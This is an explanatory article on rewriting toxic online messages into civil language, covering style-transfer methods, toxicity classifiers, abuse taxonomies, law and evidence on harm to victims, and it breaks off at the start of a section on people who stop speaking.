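# Rewriting abusive messages into civil language: how it works and where it fails

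## What does it mean to detoxify a message by rewriting it?

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of an abusive message into a non-abusive one that makes the same point. For example, "This is a stupid plan and you are an idiot for backing it" might become "This is a bad plan and you are wrong to back it." The new version keeps the objection to the plan and the criticism of the person who supports it, but removes the insult to that person's intelligence. Researchers in natural language processing have worked on the task since the late 2010s, mostly for social media and chatbots.

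Detoxifying a message takes more than deleting the rude words. Without "stupid" and "idiot", the example becomes "This is a plan and you are an for backing it", which is ungrammatical and, worse, no longer contains an objection, because "stupid" expressed the writer's opinion of the plan. In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, a report on a competition between detoxification systems, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) say they told the people who prepared their data to rephrase wherever they could and delete only as a last resort.

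*AMEND* (2026), which presents a recent rewriting system, requires a rewrite to remove the toxic expression, keep the underlying proposition and read fluently. "Lovely weather today" is polite and fluent, but it doesn't keep the proposition in the sentence about the plan. A system that only added up a score for each requirement could still rate it well, so the system in *AMEND* discards any candidate that scores too low on meaning or fluency before ranking the rest.

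### Style and content

Researchers treat text detoxification as a case of text style transfer, which means rewriting a text so that its manner changes and its content does not. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, surveyed more than 100 articles on the subject, covering attributes such as politeness, emotion and humor. One of their examples turns the informal "Come and sit!" into "Please consider taking a seat." In mathematical terms, a style transfer system models

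$$p(x' \mid a', x),$$

the probability of each possible output sentence $x'$, given the wanted style $a'$ and the original sentence $x$. For the example above, $x$ is the sentence about the stupid plan and $a'$ is "non-offensive". The presence of $x$ is what makes this rewriting. A system that received only the style could answer with any polite sentence at all. Mukherjee and Dušek (2024), in *Text Style Transfer*, draw the same line between generating new text in a given style and changing the style of a text that already exists.

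It is less clear where style ends and content begins. A linguist would treat manner as style and meaning as content. Most machine-learning work, as Jin and colleagues explain, instead compares two collections of text and treats whatever differs between them as style and whatever stays constant as content. This is convenient, but it can count a change in meaning as a change in style. Mukherjee and Dušek, for example, include changing "The food is tasteless" to "The food is delicious" among their basic examples of style transfer, although the two sentences express opposite opinions.

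Jin and colleagues recognize this difficulty, and they classify the switch from negative to positive reviews as a matter of "content preferences" and toxicity as a matter of style. But the toxicity data has the same origin as the rest. For one of the collections they list, researchers crawled Reddit using a list of restricted words and collected 350,000 offensive sentences and 7 million non-offensive ones. If the offensive sentences also contain more disagreement than the others, nothing in the data indicates that the disagreement should be kept.

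A parallel corpus, a set of toxic sentences each paired with a non-toxic rewrite, removes some of this ambiguity because people decide case by case what stays. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite more than 12,000 toxic English sentences. One rewrite of "so why would anyone believe this moron?" ends in "this person" and another in "somebody like him". Both keep the question, but "somebody like him" also keeps a little of the contempt.

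By 2025 the competition that Dementieva and colleagues ran had pairs in 15 languages. Its French part gives a rough idea of how much of a message survives careful rewriting. A trained linguist rewrote 600 toxic comments by hand, and the organisers asked a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language) to compare each rewrite with its original. The model classified only 10.8% of the rewrites as "same content". It found a slight change of tone in 61.6%, reduced emotional intensity in 24.3%, and a real loss of content in the few that remained. A model's grades should be treated with some caution, but like the example of the plan, they suggest that making "the same point" in practice means making the same claim in a calmer tone.

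Large language models can also rewrite messages by following a written instruction, or prompt, without any pairs to learn from. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reproduces one such prompt, which instructs the model to find every toxic element in the sentence, remove each or replace it with neutral terms, keep the structure and tone close to the original, and output only the revised sentence. The list of things to remove includes attacks, insults and threats, but also "politically sensitive material" and "impolite expressions". The model must also preserve the "original viewpoint and emotional tone". These requirements conflict when the message is an angry one about politics, and the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority. In *A Survey of Text Style Transfer*, Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues (2024) describe large language models as highly sensitive to their prompts, so the exact wording matters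 too.

### Toxicity and how programs measure it

Researchers call text toxic if it is rude, insulting, threatening or hateful, though the exact definition varies between datasets. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. For example, calling someone an idiot for backing a plan is toxic but isn't hate speech.

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to count as toxic, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting systems depend on classifiers both to pick out the messages that need rewriting and to check whether the rewrites are clean. Logacheva and colleagues, for instance, sent their crowd workers only sentences that a classifier had marked as toxic with a confidence above 0.8.

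The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered for free since 2017. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. The closure prompted *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the tool. The review's criticisms of the tool are a good guide to what a toxicity score means.

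Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the people who labelled the training examples could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of that definition, so Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, learned a looser definition than the published one. Its score expresses its confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming that half of all comments are, which is true of no real discussion. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't measure how bad the comment is or how many readers would object to it. Perspective also scores each text in isolation, so "You idiot" gets the same score between old friends as between strangers. Hartmann and colleagues direct these criticisms at Perspective, but they note that most classifiers of the period also ignored context, and that classifiers of this type commonly produce scores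 that match no real-world quantity.

Toxicity scores are also used in what researchers call model detoxification. Whereas text detoxification changes a message, model detoxification changes a language model, its training data, or its decoding (the procedure by which it picks its next word) so that the model produces less abusive text. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective to remove toxic text from the material on which they trained language models. Text and model detoxification share methods, which is one reason people confuse them. In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko list the detoxification of language models and the fight against toxic speech on social networks as separate applications of the same rewriting techniques. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) combines the two activities by having a language model rewrite the toxic texts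 in a dataset while preserving their meaning. The rewritten texts are used as training material and are not sent to anyone as messages.

### The proposal of 2022

In *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Melnyk, Nogueira dos Santos and Padhi (2018) presented what they believed to be the first system for countering online abuse by rewriting it. In their later survey, Jin and colleagues make the case for this use in one paragraph of section 7.3.1, on the social impact of style transfer. They sort applications into beneficial, neutral and double-edged, and class "malicious-to-normal" rewriting as beneficial.

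Abusive language ranges from profanity and trolling to cyberbullying and hate speech. It harms people, and studies link cyberbullying with stress and suicidal thoughts. Automatic rewriting could help with moderation, for which Facebook and Instagram reportedly employ 30,000 people. The same technique could keep chatbots from producing bad content.

Jin and colleagues test none of these claims, nor would one expect a survey of methods to do so, but some are better supported than others. The claims about the variety of abuse and the harm it does rest on earlier research that they cite, while those about moderators and chatbots are suggestions. The figure of 30,000 moderators is evidence that platforms devote a great deal of labour to abuse, but not that rewriting would save any of it. Moderators might have more to read if they had to check every rewrite against its original.

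The survey's argument also has a gap. Jin and colleagues propose asking of each application who will benefit and who will be harmed, but they name no one who might be harmed by rewriting abuse. Mukherjee and Dušek, who repeat most of the paragraph's case two years later, add the danger that people can use the same technology to generate hateful text on purpose. This takes little extra work. Melnyk and colleagues mention that their method can transfer text in both directions, though they report results only from offensive to non-offensive because that is the direction that interests them.

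### Rewriting beside the usual moderation tools

Platforms already have ways of dealing with the message about the stupid plan. Article 3(t) of the EU's Digital Services Act defines content moderation as what online services do to detect, identify and address content that is illegal or breaks their terms. Its examples are ranking content lower, cutting off the money it earns, disabling access to it, removing it, and suspending or closing the account behind it. Many platforms also attach warning labels. The law's list is open-ended but does not mention rewriting.

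Platforms usually respond to objectionable content by taking it down. The European Commission keeps a public database in which platforms report their moderation decisions. Over six months in 2026, it received about 3.7 billion reports, and the most common restrictions were disabling access to content and removing it. Platforms fully automated 42% of the decisions. These figures cover all kinds of content, including unsafe products in online shops, so they are evidence of how platforms moderate in general, but very weak evidence of how they handle insults.

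Each of these tools acts on the message as a whole. If the platform removes the comment about the plan, the objection disappears with the insult. If the platform ranks it lower, fewer people see either. A warning label leaves both in place for anyone who clicks through, including the person the writer called an idiot. Blocking the writer or suspending the account shuts out whatever that person would have written next, including anything civil. Rewriting is meant to remove only the insult and keep the opinion in the discussion.

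That promise is the main reason researchers give for the work. Logacheva and colleagues complain that detecting harmful messages offers no proactive way of fighting them "besides deletion", and propose rewriting as a way to keep the useful content. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise object that detection finds the problem but doesn't provide a tool to fix it. Melnyk and colleagues argue that readers may prefer a polite version of a post to no post at all, and that writers warned that a message will be blocked may decide to use an acceptable version shown next to the warning. These are plausible guesses about behaviour, but no writers or readers took part in the paper's experiments, which measured whether a classifier passed the rewritten sentences, how close they stayed to the originals and how fluent they were.

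Software can rewrite a message at three points. Before the message is sent, it can show the writer a politer version to accept, edit or ignore. A platform or the reader's own software can soften the message after it is sent but before the reader sees it. A chatbot can also clean up its own draft reply before showing it to the user. *RUSSE-2022* (2022), the report on a Russian-language detoxification competition, lists this use along with suggesting calmer wording for social media posts. Jin and colleagues also mention chatbots, but they don't say whether their assistant for moderators would approach the writer before posting or change the message afterwards, so it is unclear whether the writer would have any say in the new wording.

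## What forms does online abuse take?

The sentence "This is a stupid plan and you are an idiot for backing it" attacks an idea and then a person. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) would count only the attack on the person as abuse. Its definition excludes attacks on ideologies, countries and belief systems so that people can criticise these freely. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity has no such exception, so both "stupid" and "idiot" can count towards a message being judged toxic.

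Researchers classify abuse in many ways and disagree about most of the boundaries. These disagreements matter for rewriting because the definition a system's designers choose determines which messages it changes.

### Target and directness

*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) classifies abuse by whether it targets a particular person or organisation or a whole category of people, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Many later taxonomies build on these two distinctions. The invented examples below show the four combinations, with "Northlander" standing for any nationality.

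| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Against a person** | "You are an idiot, Sam." | "Did you think of that all by yourself, Sam?" |
| **Against a group** | "Northlanders are scum." | "Count the spoons after a Northlander visits." |

Explicit abuse is clear from the text itself, usually because of a particular word, so a program can find much of it with a word list. Recognizing implicit abuse depends on what the reader knows. The question to Sam could be sincere, and a reader who misses the accusation of theft won't see the remark about spoons as abuse. Some writers also use code. Waseem and colleagues cite forum users who wrote "Google" and "Skype" in place of slurs for Black and Jewish people, and a word list can't block those names without also blocking ordinary talk about software.

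Waseem and colleagues also argue that people agree more easily about abuse when it has an identifiable victim. They cite 93% agreement among annotators (the people who label messages for researchers) on cyberbullying, and a kappa of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 on harassment, offensive language and hate speech. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 93% is a plain percentage and kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

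$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each of two annotators marks one message in ten as bullying. If they did so at random they would still agree on 82% of the messages, mostly by both calling a message harmless. Agreement of 93% would then give a kappa of about 0.61, at the bottom of the range for hate speech.

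### Profanity, insults and threats

Profanity is defined by word choice alone. Jigsaw defines it for its Perspective classifier as swear words, curse words and other obscene language, as reproduced in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020). Profanity doesn't have to attack anyone, as in "I dropped the bloody cake."

Perspective defines an insult as any "insulting, inflammatory, or negative comment" about a person or group, and the word "negative" makes the definition very broad. The civil version of the example in the previous section ends with "you are wrong to back it", which is a negative comment about a person, so it is still an insult if the definition is read literally.

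In the same set of definitions, a threat describes an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. *Introducing CAD* (2021), by Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, defines threatening language more broadly. It includes wishing harm on a group and encouraging others to cause it, and it counts social exclusion and emotional abuse as harm. One of its examples is a demand to kick immigrants out, which mentions no injury.

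### Hate speech

Whether abuse counts as hate speech depends on the group the target belongs to. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts both attacks on a group for a protected characteristic and incitement to violence or hatred against the group. "Northlanders are scum" is therefore hate speech, while "Accountants are scum" usually isn't, because occupation is not usually a protected characteristic.

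Researchers disagree about how severe an attack must be to count as hate speech. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues describe a collection of 100,000 tweets whose creators labelled only threats and incitement to violence as "hate speech", and labelled humiliation, discrimination and insults as "offensive language". In three other datasets, all of these count as hate speech. In a collection that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, even criticising a minority without a well-founded argument counts as hate speech.

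Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets of hateful or otherwise abusive text and found that the creators of 23 gave no definition. The creators of 71 had borrowed one, and those of 41 had written their own. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single definition could be complete, and would prefer that researchers document the assumptions behind the one they use.

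### Harassment, cyberbullying and trolling

Harassment, cyberbullying and trolling are forms of conduct, and a single message often can't establish them.

Harassment has no standard definition. *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026) finds that most definitions describe behaviour that is unwanted and that violates someone's dignity by creating a hostile, degrading or offensive environment. Researchers judge this from the standpoint of the victim or a third party because they can rarely confirm what an online sender intended. *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2025) instead defines harassment as threatening or repetitive abuse through digital channels. A single degrading remark could count as harassment because of its effect on the victim, but it would not meet this second definition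 unless it was threatening.

Huang and colleagues define cyberbullying as repeated, deliberate online aggression toward someone in a relatively vulnerable position. Repetition and unequal power distinguish it from other online abuse. A single "Nice haircut" is harmless, but it becomes bullying when ten classmates send it to the same child every morning, and rewording any one of the messages wouldn't help much.

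Waseem and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers shared a common understanding of cyberbullying. Huang and colleagues now write that it has no stable boundaries, and that many computational studies simply look for offensive posts. *Harassment on TikTok* (2026) adds that many older definitions omit repetition, malicious intent and unequal power. The earlier and later assessments can both be right, because most of the studies behind the 2017 claim asked annotators only whether a post contained bullying or harassment. People can agree on that without checking who has power over whom or how often the messages arrive.

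Trolling depends on the intent to provoke. *Trawling for Trolling* (2020) defines it as content meant to be disruptive or inflammatory, including fairly mild insults, and criticizes most abuse datasets for ignoring it. Waseem and colleagues add that trolls usually target an online community. On a forum for cat owners, "Aren't dogs just better?" is trolling if the writer wants a quarrel and a clumsy question if not. Readers can't tell which from the words alone, the same problem that led harassment researchers to stop defining harassment by intent. *Opir* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, avoids part of this problem by putting trolling, spam and calls for group attacks under "abusive disruption", separate from harassment.

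### Toxicity as the umbrella term

Many studies measure toxicity instead of choosing among these forms. Much of the field adopted the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, under which a comment is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) uses toxicity in this sense as the top-level concept, with profanity, abuse, cyberbullying and hate beneath it. The review justifies this choice by arguing that the definition shifts attention from what a comment says to how it says it and what effect it has.

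That also makes toxicity a convenient target for rewriting, which changes how a thing is said. But the term doesn't fit every kind of abuse grouped under it. The daily "Nice haircut" message, for example, is cyberbullying, but a reader who saw it only once wouldn't call it rude.

The part of the definition about leaving a discussion is also problematic. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when toxic content was removed from their feeds, and an observational study in which toxic Twitter conversations had larger and deeper trees of replies. The same comment can evidently drive one reader away and draw another in, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

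### One message under several labels, or none

The forms overlap. "Shut up, you lazy Northlander, or I'll break your arm" is an insult, a threat and hate speech, and it is also harassment if the sender repeats it every day. For other messages, the category depends on whose definition a researcher uses.

A friendly swear word, as in "You did it, you magnificent bastard!", may be labelled offensive under one scheme and neutral under another. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reproduces the labelling rule for OLID, a widely known dataset of offensive tweets from 2019, under which any post containing profanity is offensive. Vidgen and colleagues would probably label the message neutral, since their example of a neutral comment is "I've had a right bloody day of it".

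Researchers disagree more sharply about quoted slurs. For example, someone might report that a colleague used a slur in a meeting, and repeat the word. The first criterion for hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's collection is the use of a racist or sexist slur, with no exception for quotation. Vidgen and colleagues have a separate non-abusive category for slurs that a writer uses to comment on or counter prejudice, or that the targeted group has reclaimed.

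Conversely, a message can be abusive without being rude. "I'm sure Northlanders mean well, but they aren't suited to demanding work" would pass a profanity filter, but HatEval, one of the datasets that Fortuna and colleagues compare, expressly includes claims that link people's origin to laziness or low ability. In *THOS* (2023), a collection of tweets that annotators labelled separately for hate and for offensive language, about 55% of the hate speech contained no offensive language. The exact share depends on how the tweets were chosen, but it is far too large for a system to rely on a word list.

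### Do datasets mean the same thing by the same label?

Fortuna and colleagues tested this on six English-language datasets from Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. They turned each message into a vector, a list of numbers representing its words, and averaged the vectors for each label. Labels with the same meaning should have similar averages.

Labels with similar meanings often didn't match across datasets. "Toxicity" in the Wikipedia data and "aggression" in the Facebook data are both umbrella terms, but the averages for the two labels were not close. Sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection resembled toxic Wikipedia comments more than they resembled the misogynous tweets in another Twitter dataset. Some labels were inconsistent even within a dataset. The Wikipedia scheme treats obscenity and insults as kinds of toxicity, yet 317 comments were labeled "obscene" but not "toxic", and 301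 were labeled "insult" but not "toxic".

The distances are imperfect evidence that the labels differ in meaning, because averaged word vectors also reflect topic and platform. Fortuna and colleagues suspect that the Wikipedia labels cluster together partly because the comments come from Wikipedia. The internal contradictions and the written definitions are better evidence.

A second experiment, in which they ran Perspective on all six datasets, has a similar weakness. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are toxic with the share of toxic messages that the classifier flags. Perspective did better on a Twitter dataset by Davidson and colleagues than on the Wikipedia comments, although Jigsaw had released the Wikipedia data. About 83% of the tweets were hateful or offensive, against about 10% of the Wikipedia comments, so a program that flagged every message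 would score 0.91 on the tweets and 0.18 on the comments. Differences in definition may well explain part of Perspective's result, but the different shares of abusive messages could also explain a good deal of it.

### Taxonomies of 2025 and 2026

Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues tried to reconcile the 119 labels used across 18 datasets and arrived at 5 categories, 17 dimensions and 100 characteristics. Their scheme gives each abusive text a separate value for target, intensity, directness and theme, so a single message can be threatening, explicit, aimed at an individual and about religion. This handles overlap much better than a list of competing labels. It also keeps the two questions from 2017, about target and directness, and adds intensity and theme.

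Researchers still disagree despite the scheme. Vidgen and colleagues class replies that challenge abuse, even hateful ones, as non-abusive counter speech, whereas Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues class hateful replies as abuse, whatever provoked them. They also class stereotypes as "derogation", while *ALTO* (2026), which presents a corpus of gender-based abuse from Africa and the Levant, classes them as "animosity" and reserves "derogation" for explicit insults.

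Other recent taxonomies are designed for a practical purpose. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) describes a system that replies to hate speech and sorts it by the kind of reply needed, with separate categories for stereotypes, conspiracy theories, misinformation, dehumanising comparisons and hate that makes no factual claim. In a dataset of video game chat that appears in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, a message is toxic if it harms reasonable enjoyment of the game. That definition would suit a political forum poorly, because a good argument may spoil someone's enjoyment there. Because the purposes differ so much, a single taxonomy for all of them seems unlikely, and perhaps not worth the effort.

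### Reading the whole conversation

Annotators for most datasets see each message on its own. For the Contextual Abuse Dataset (CAD), Vidgen and colleagues instead asked trained annotators to read entire Reddit threads in order. The dataset contains about 25,000 posts and comments from 16 communities. Two annotators labelled each entry, and the team discussed every disagreement with an expert until they reached a consensus.

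The annotators chose among six categories. Three are for abuse, which can target an identity such as race or gender, an affiliation such as a party or profession, or a person. The other three are counter speech, non-hateful slurs and neutral content. For each abusive label, the annotators also recorded whether the entry alone was enough to justify it or whether they had needed earlier messages. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes about wanting to shoot members of some group and another replies "Go do it!" Without the first message, the reply could be harmless, such as encouragement to enter a marathon.

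Annotators needed earlier messages for roughly 25% to 32% of the abusive labels in CAD. Abusive labels make up about 19% of all the labels, so those that depended on context come to between 5% and 6% of the total. That figure can be compared with one from an earlier study of Wikipedia comments that Vidgen and colleagues cite, which is also a share of all the data. In that study, showing annotators the preceding comment affected at least 5% of the data.

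Programs that process each message in isolation miss much of this abuse. Vidgen and colleagues trained a language model called BERT to sort the entries without their threads. It found 60.1% of the identity-directed abuse that annotators could recognise from the entry alone, and 25.3% of the abuse they could recognise only with earlier messages. The gap is expected because the model lacked those earlier messages, and a rewriting system that receives only the message would lack them too.

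In CAD, implicit hostility accounts for 58% of the labels for identity-directed abuse, explicit derogation for 38% and threats for about 1%. Vidgen and colleagues chose communities where they expected abuse, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Agreement between annotators was limited even though they read the thread, with an initial kappa of 0.583 overall and only 0.267 for counter speech.

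### Unlawful speech and speech that breaks the rules

None of these research labels indicates whether a message is illegal, which depends on the country. Platforms can also forbid many messages that the law allows.

In Germany, even ordinary insults can be illegal. Section 185 of the Criminal Code makes insult an offence, so calling a stranger an idiot in public can lead to a fine. Section 130 covers incitement to hatred against national, religious and ethnic groups. The Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, including content that violated either section. Hartmann and colleagues mention the act as one reason platforms turned to automated moderation.

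In the United States, the First Amendment protects most insults and most hate speech from government punishment. A bias motive matters mainly when there is already a crime. *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web* (Balayn, Yang and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Justice Department definition that concerns crimes in which the offender selects victims for characteristics such as race, religion or disability.

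The First Amendment does not protect true threats, but prosecutors must prove that the speaker was at least reckless about how threatening the messages would seem. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who kept blocking him. Some told her to die. Another asked whether he had seen her in a white Jeep, a question that is civil in wording but alarming from a stranger who is watching her. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the state had not shown that he was at least reckless.

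The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a US platform may delete an insult that no US court could punish. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, so a message that broke a platform's rules one year may be acceptable the next without any change in the law.

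## What harm does online abuse do to its targets?

Jin and colleagues argue that abuse does enough harm to be worth rewriting. They rely on two publications from 2014, a meta-analysis of research on cyberbullying and a Finnish survey of teenagers who had encountered hate online. Later research confirms that victims of online abuse are more distressed than other people, but it is less clear how much of this distress the abuse causes.

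### The two studies behind the proposal

In the meta-analysis *Bullying in the digital age*, Kowalski and colleagues (2014) pooled the results of 131 studies of cyberbullying, mostly among school and college students. Of the factors they examined, stress and suicidal thoughts were the most strongly associated with being a victim. They warn that they can't tell from their results what causes what, and that estimates based on fewer than five studies may not hold more widely.

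*Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors* (Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues, 2024) covers 56 meta-analyses, including the one from 2014. The median correlation between being cyberbullied and problems such as anxiety, depression and stress was 0.24. For self-harm and suicidal behaviour it was 0.29, with individual estimates from 0.04 to 0.40.

A correlation, written $r$, runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Here that share is $0.24^2 \approx 0.06$, or 6%. If both measures followed a bell curve, a student with above-average victimisation would have about a 58% chance of above-average distress, compared with 42% for a student with below-average victimisation. That difference is real, but victimisation would be a poor guide to how any particular student is doing. Flaws in the underlying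 studies also affect these figures, and 30 of the 56 meta-analyses did not assess the quality of the studies they pooled.

The Finnish survey, reported in *Exposure to Online Hate among Young Social Media Users* (Oksanen, Hawdon and colleagues, 2014), was much smaller, with 723 Facebook users aged 15 to 18. Of these, 67% had seen hate material and 21% had also been victims of it. *Disquieted by online hate* (2019) gives the period for the 67% figure as the previous three months. The material mostly concerned sexual orientation, physical appearance and ethnicity. Victims were more likely than others to be unhappy, but they also had weaker attachments to their families and were more likely to have been physically attacked offline.

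The Finnish survey is good evidence that hate was a common sight for these teenagers. It is still common for others. The Portugal Brief's *Fifty-Two Percent of Portugal's Children Ran Into Online Hate Speech Last Year* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 2,111 Portuguese children aged 9 to 17, in which 52% had encountered online hate speech within a year, as had 72% of those aged 16 and 17. The Finnish survey is weak evidence of harm, however, because Oksanen and colleagues questioned everyone only once. They cannot tell whether the hate made its victims unhappy, and a teenager who has been beaten up has other reasons to be unhappy.

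### Does the abuse cause the distress?

Distress can come before online abuse. A depressed teenager may have fewer friends to step in, spend more time online and read hostility into an ambiguous message. According to Kasturiratna and colleagues, existing problems make people more vulnerable to bullying, which then makes those problems worse.

Cyberbullying also tends to accompany in-person bullying. The classmates who send someone insults online may also bully them at school, and researchers who ask only about the messages will attribute the harm from both to the messages. Kowalski and colleagues identified the separate contribution of cyberbullying as a question for future research.

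Longitudinal studies, which question the same people more than once, help show whether the bullying or the symptoms came first. Lee, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberbullying Victimization and Mental Health Symptoms Among Children and Adolescents*, pooled 27 of them, covering 13,497 people aged 8 to 19, and found a weak positive association between being cyberbullied and later symptoms. The Australian Institute of Family Studies, in its summary *Long-term effects of cyberbullying victimisation on child and adolescent mental health* (2026), reports that the link is clearest for depression and anxiety. Shahrour and Ibrahim (2026), in *From Exposure to Psychological Harm*, give the pooled correlation as 0.23 and caution that it does not isolate a causal effect. A child who was depressed at both surveys raises the correlation as much as one who became depressed in between.

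In *Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents*, Nagata, Shim and colleagues (2025) followed 9,799 US children, mostly aged 11 or 12, for a year. At the start, about 9% said they had ever been cyberbullied. A year later, these children scored 1.85 points higher than the others for depressive problems, on a scale where the typical spread between children (the standard deviation) was about 6 points. After the researchers adjusted for family background and earlier symptoms, the gap was 0.61 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 1.19). When they also adjusted for screen time, it was no longer statistically significant.

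So about two thirds of the original gap disappeared. Bullying may still have contributed to that part. The question covered the child's whole life, so some of the earlier symptoms may have come from earlier bullying, and adjusting for them would then remove a real effect.

The result for suicidal behaviours held up better, with odds 2.62 times as high among cyberbullied children after adjustment (confidence interval 1.73 to 3.98). These behaviours include passive thoughts of suicide as well as attempts, and only 2.8% of all children reported any. The ratio therefore corresponds to very roughly 6% of cyberbullied children against 2.5% of the rest. Nagata and colleagues did not adjust for offline bullying, which could explain some of the difference. They also cite a study of more than 16,000 adolescents in India, which found a clear association between cyberbullying and suicidal thoughts at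 the time of the bullying (odds ratio 2.50) but almost none three years later (1.08).

Another way to get closer to cause is to compare people with themselves. In *Developmental Relations Between Peer Victimization, Emotional Symptoms, and Disability/Chronic Condition in Adolescence*, which concerns mistreatment by peers in general, the researchers split each adolescent's score at each survey into parts:

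$$x_{it} = \mu_t + b_i + w_{it}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average for everyone at survey $t$, $b_i$ is how far adolescent $i$ usually is from that average, and $w_{it}$ is how far the adolescent is from their own usual level at that survey. If mistreatment causes lasting distress, an adolescent who is mistreated more than usual at one survey should have more symptoms than usual at the next.

The researchers found no significant effect of that kind in either direction. Adolescents who were generally mistreated more were also generally more distressed (a strong correlation of 0.54). Within the same survey, adolescents also had more symptoms when they were mistreated more than usual, with correlations of 0.38 at the first survey and 0.24 at the second. Mistreatment may cause distress that fades before the next survey, or a bad year at home or at school may cause both the mistreatment and the distress.

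Twin studies also suggest that the effects fade. If only one twin is bullied, differences between the two can't come from the family they share or, for identical twins, from their genes. Shahrour and Ibrahim report that such comparisons support a direct effect of bullying on several problems at the time, but that in one study most of the effects had weakened after five years, except those on paranoid and disorganised thinking. They also cite a meta-analysis of quasi-experimental studies, which use statistical designs to imitate an experiment. It found harmful effects, but smaller ones than in ordinary observational research.

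Some evidence does suggest that bullying causes lasting harm. *Longitudinal Evidence on Peer Victimisation and Persistent Mental Health Outcomes in Youth* describes a Danish study in which the risk of depression at 28 was higher for people bullied at two points in adolescence than for those bullied at one. We would expect this pattern if bullying causes depression, although long-standing vulnerability could also lead to repeated bullying. Shahrour and Ibrahim conclude that bullying probably causes some problems over some periods, which seems right and is a more modest claim than the raw correlations suggest. Most of the stricter evidence concerns bullying in general, and nearly all of it concerns young people.

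### How many people does it affect?

The answer depends heavily on the question. Nagata and colleagues cite estimates of cyberbullying among US adolescents that run from 3% to 72%.

Much of the variation between surveys comes from the period each one covers. *Cyberbullying in U.S. Youth*, a collection of survey results, cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which 46% of US teenagers said they had ever been cyberbullied. In 2023, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked high school students about the previous year, 16% reported electronic bullying and 19% reported bullying at school. Surveys of children elsewhere give figures closer to that 16%. Shahrour and Ibrahim cite 15% across 44 countries and regions, with a rise between 2018 and 2022. Official Turkish statistics from November 2026, reported in Habertürk's *TÜİK* (2026), put the share at 10.2% of children aged 6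 to 17, and 73.3% of those children said the bullies were friends or peers.

In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that 29.6% of US adolescents had experienced harassment in just the previous four weeks. But this figure combines online and offline harassment and comes from a sample of 482.

The best-known figure for adults dates from September 2020, when 41% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2021) that they had experienced at least one of six kinds of online harassment. That share was the same as in 2017, though severe kinds had become more common. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found a lifetime figure of 56% in its 2024 survey (ADL, 2024). The two surveys used different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth. ADL's *Online hate and harassment*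 (2024) provides a safer comparison over time. In that report, 22% of adults had experienced severe harassment in the previous 12 months, up from 18% a year earlier, and physical threats had risen from 7% to 10%.

In Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026), 27% of 10,000 American women reported online harassment, up from nearly one in four a year earlier. Incogni sells privacy services and ran the survey with the National Organization for Women. Both have an interest in the subject, which is not a reason to dismiss the figure, but two surveys a year apart are weak evidence that abuse is escalating.

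### People who stop speaking

Abuse can also drive its targets out of a discussion, so that their opinions are lost. This matters to the case for rewriting because its supporters want to keep opinions that deleting abusive messages would remove.

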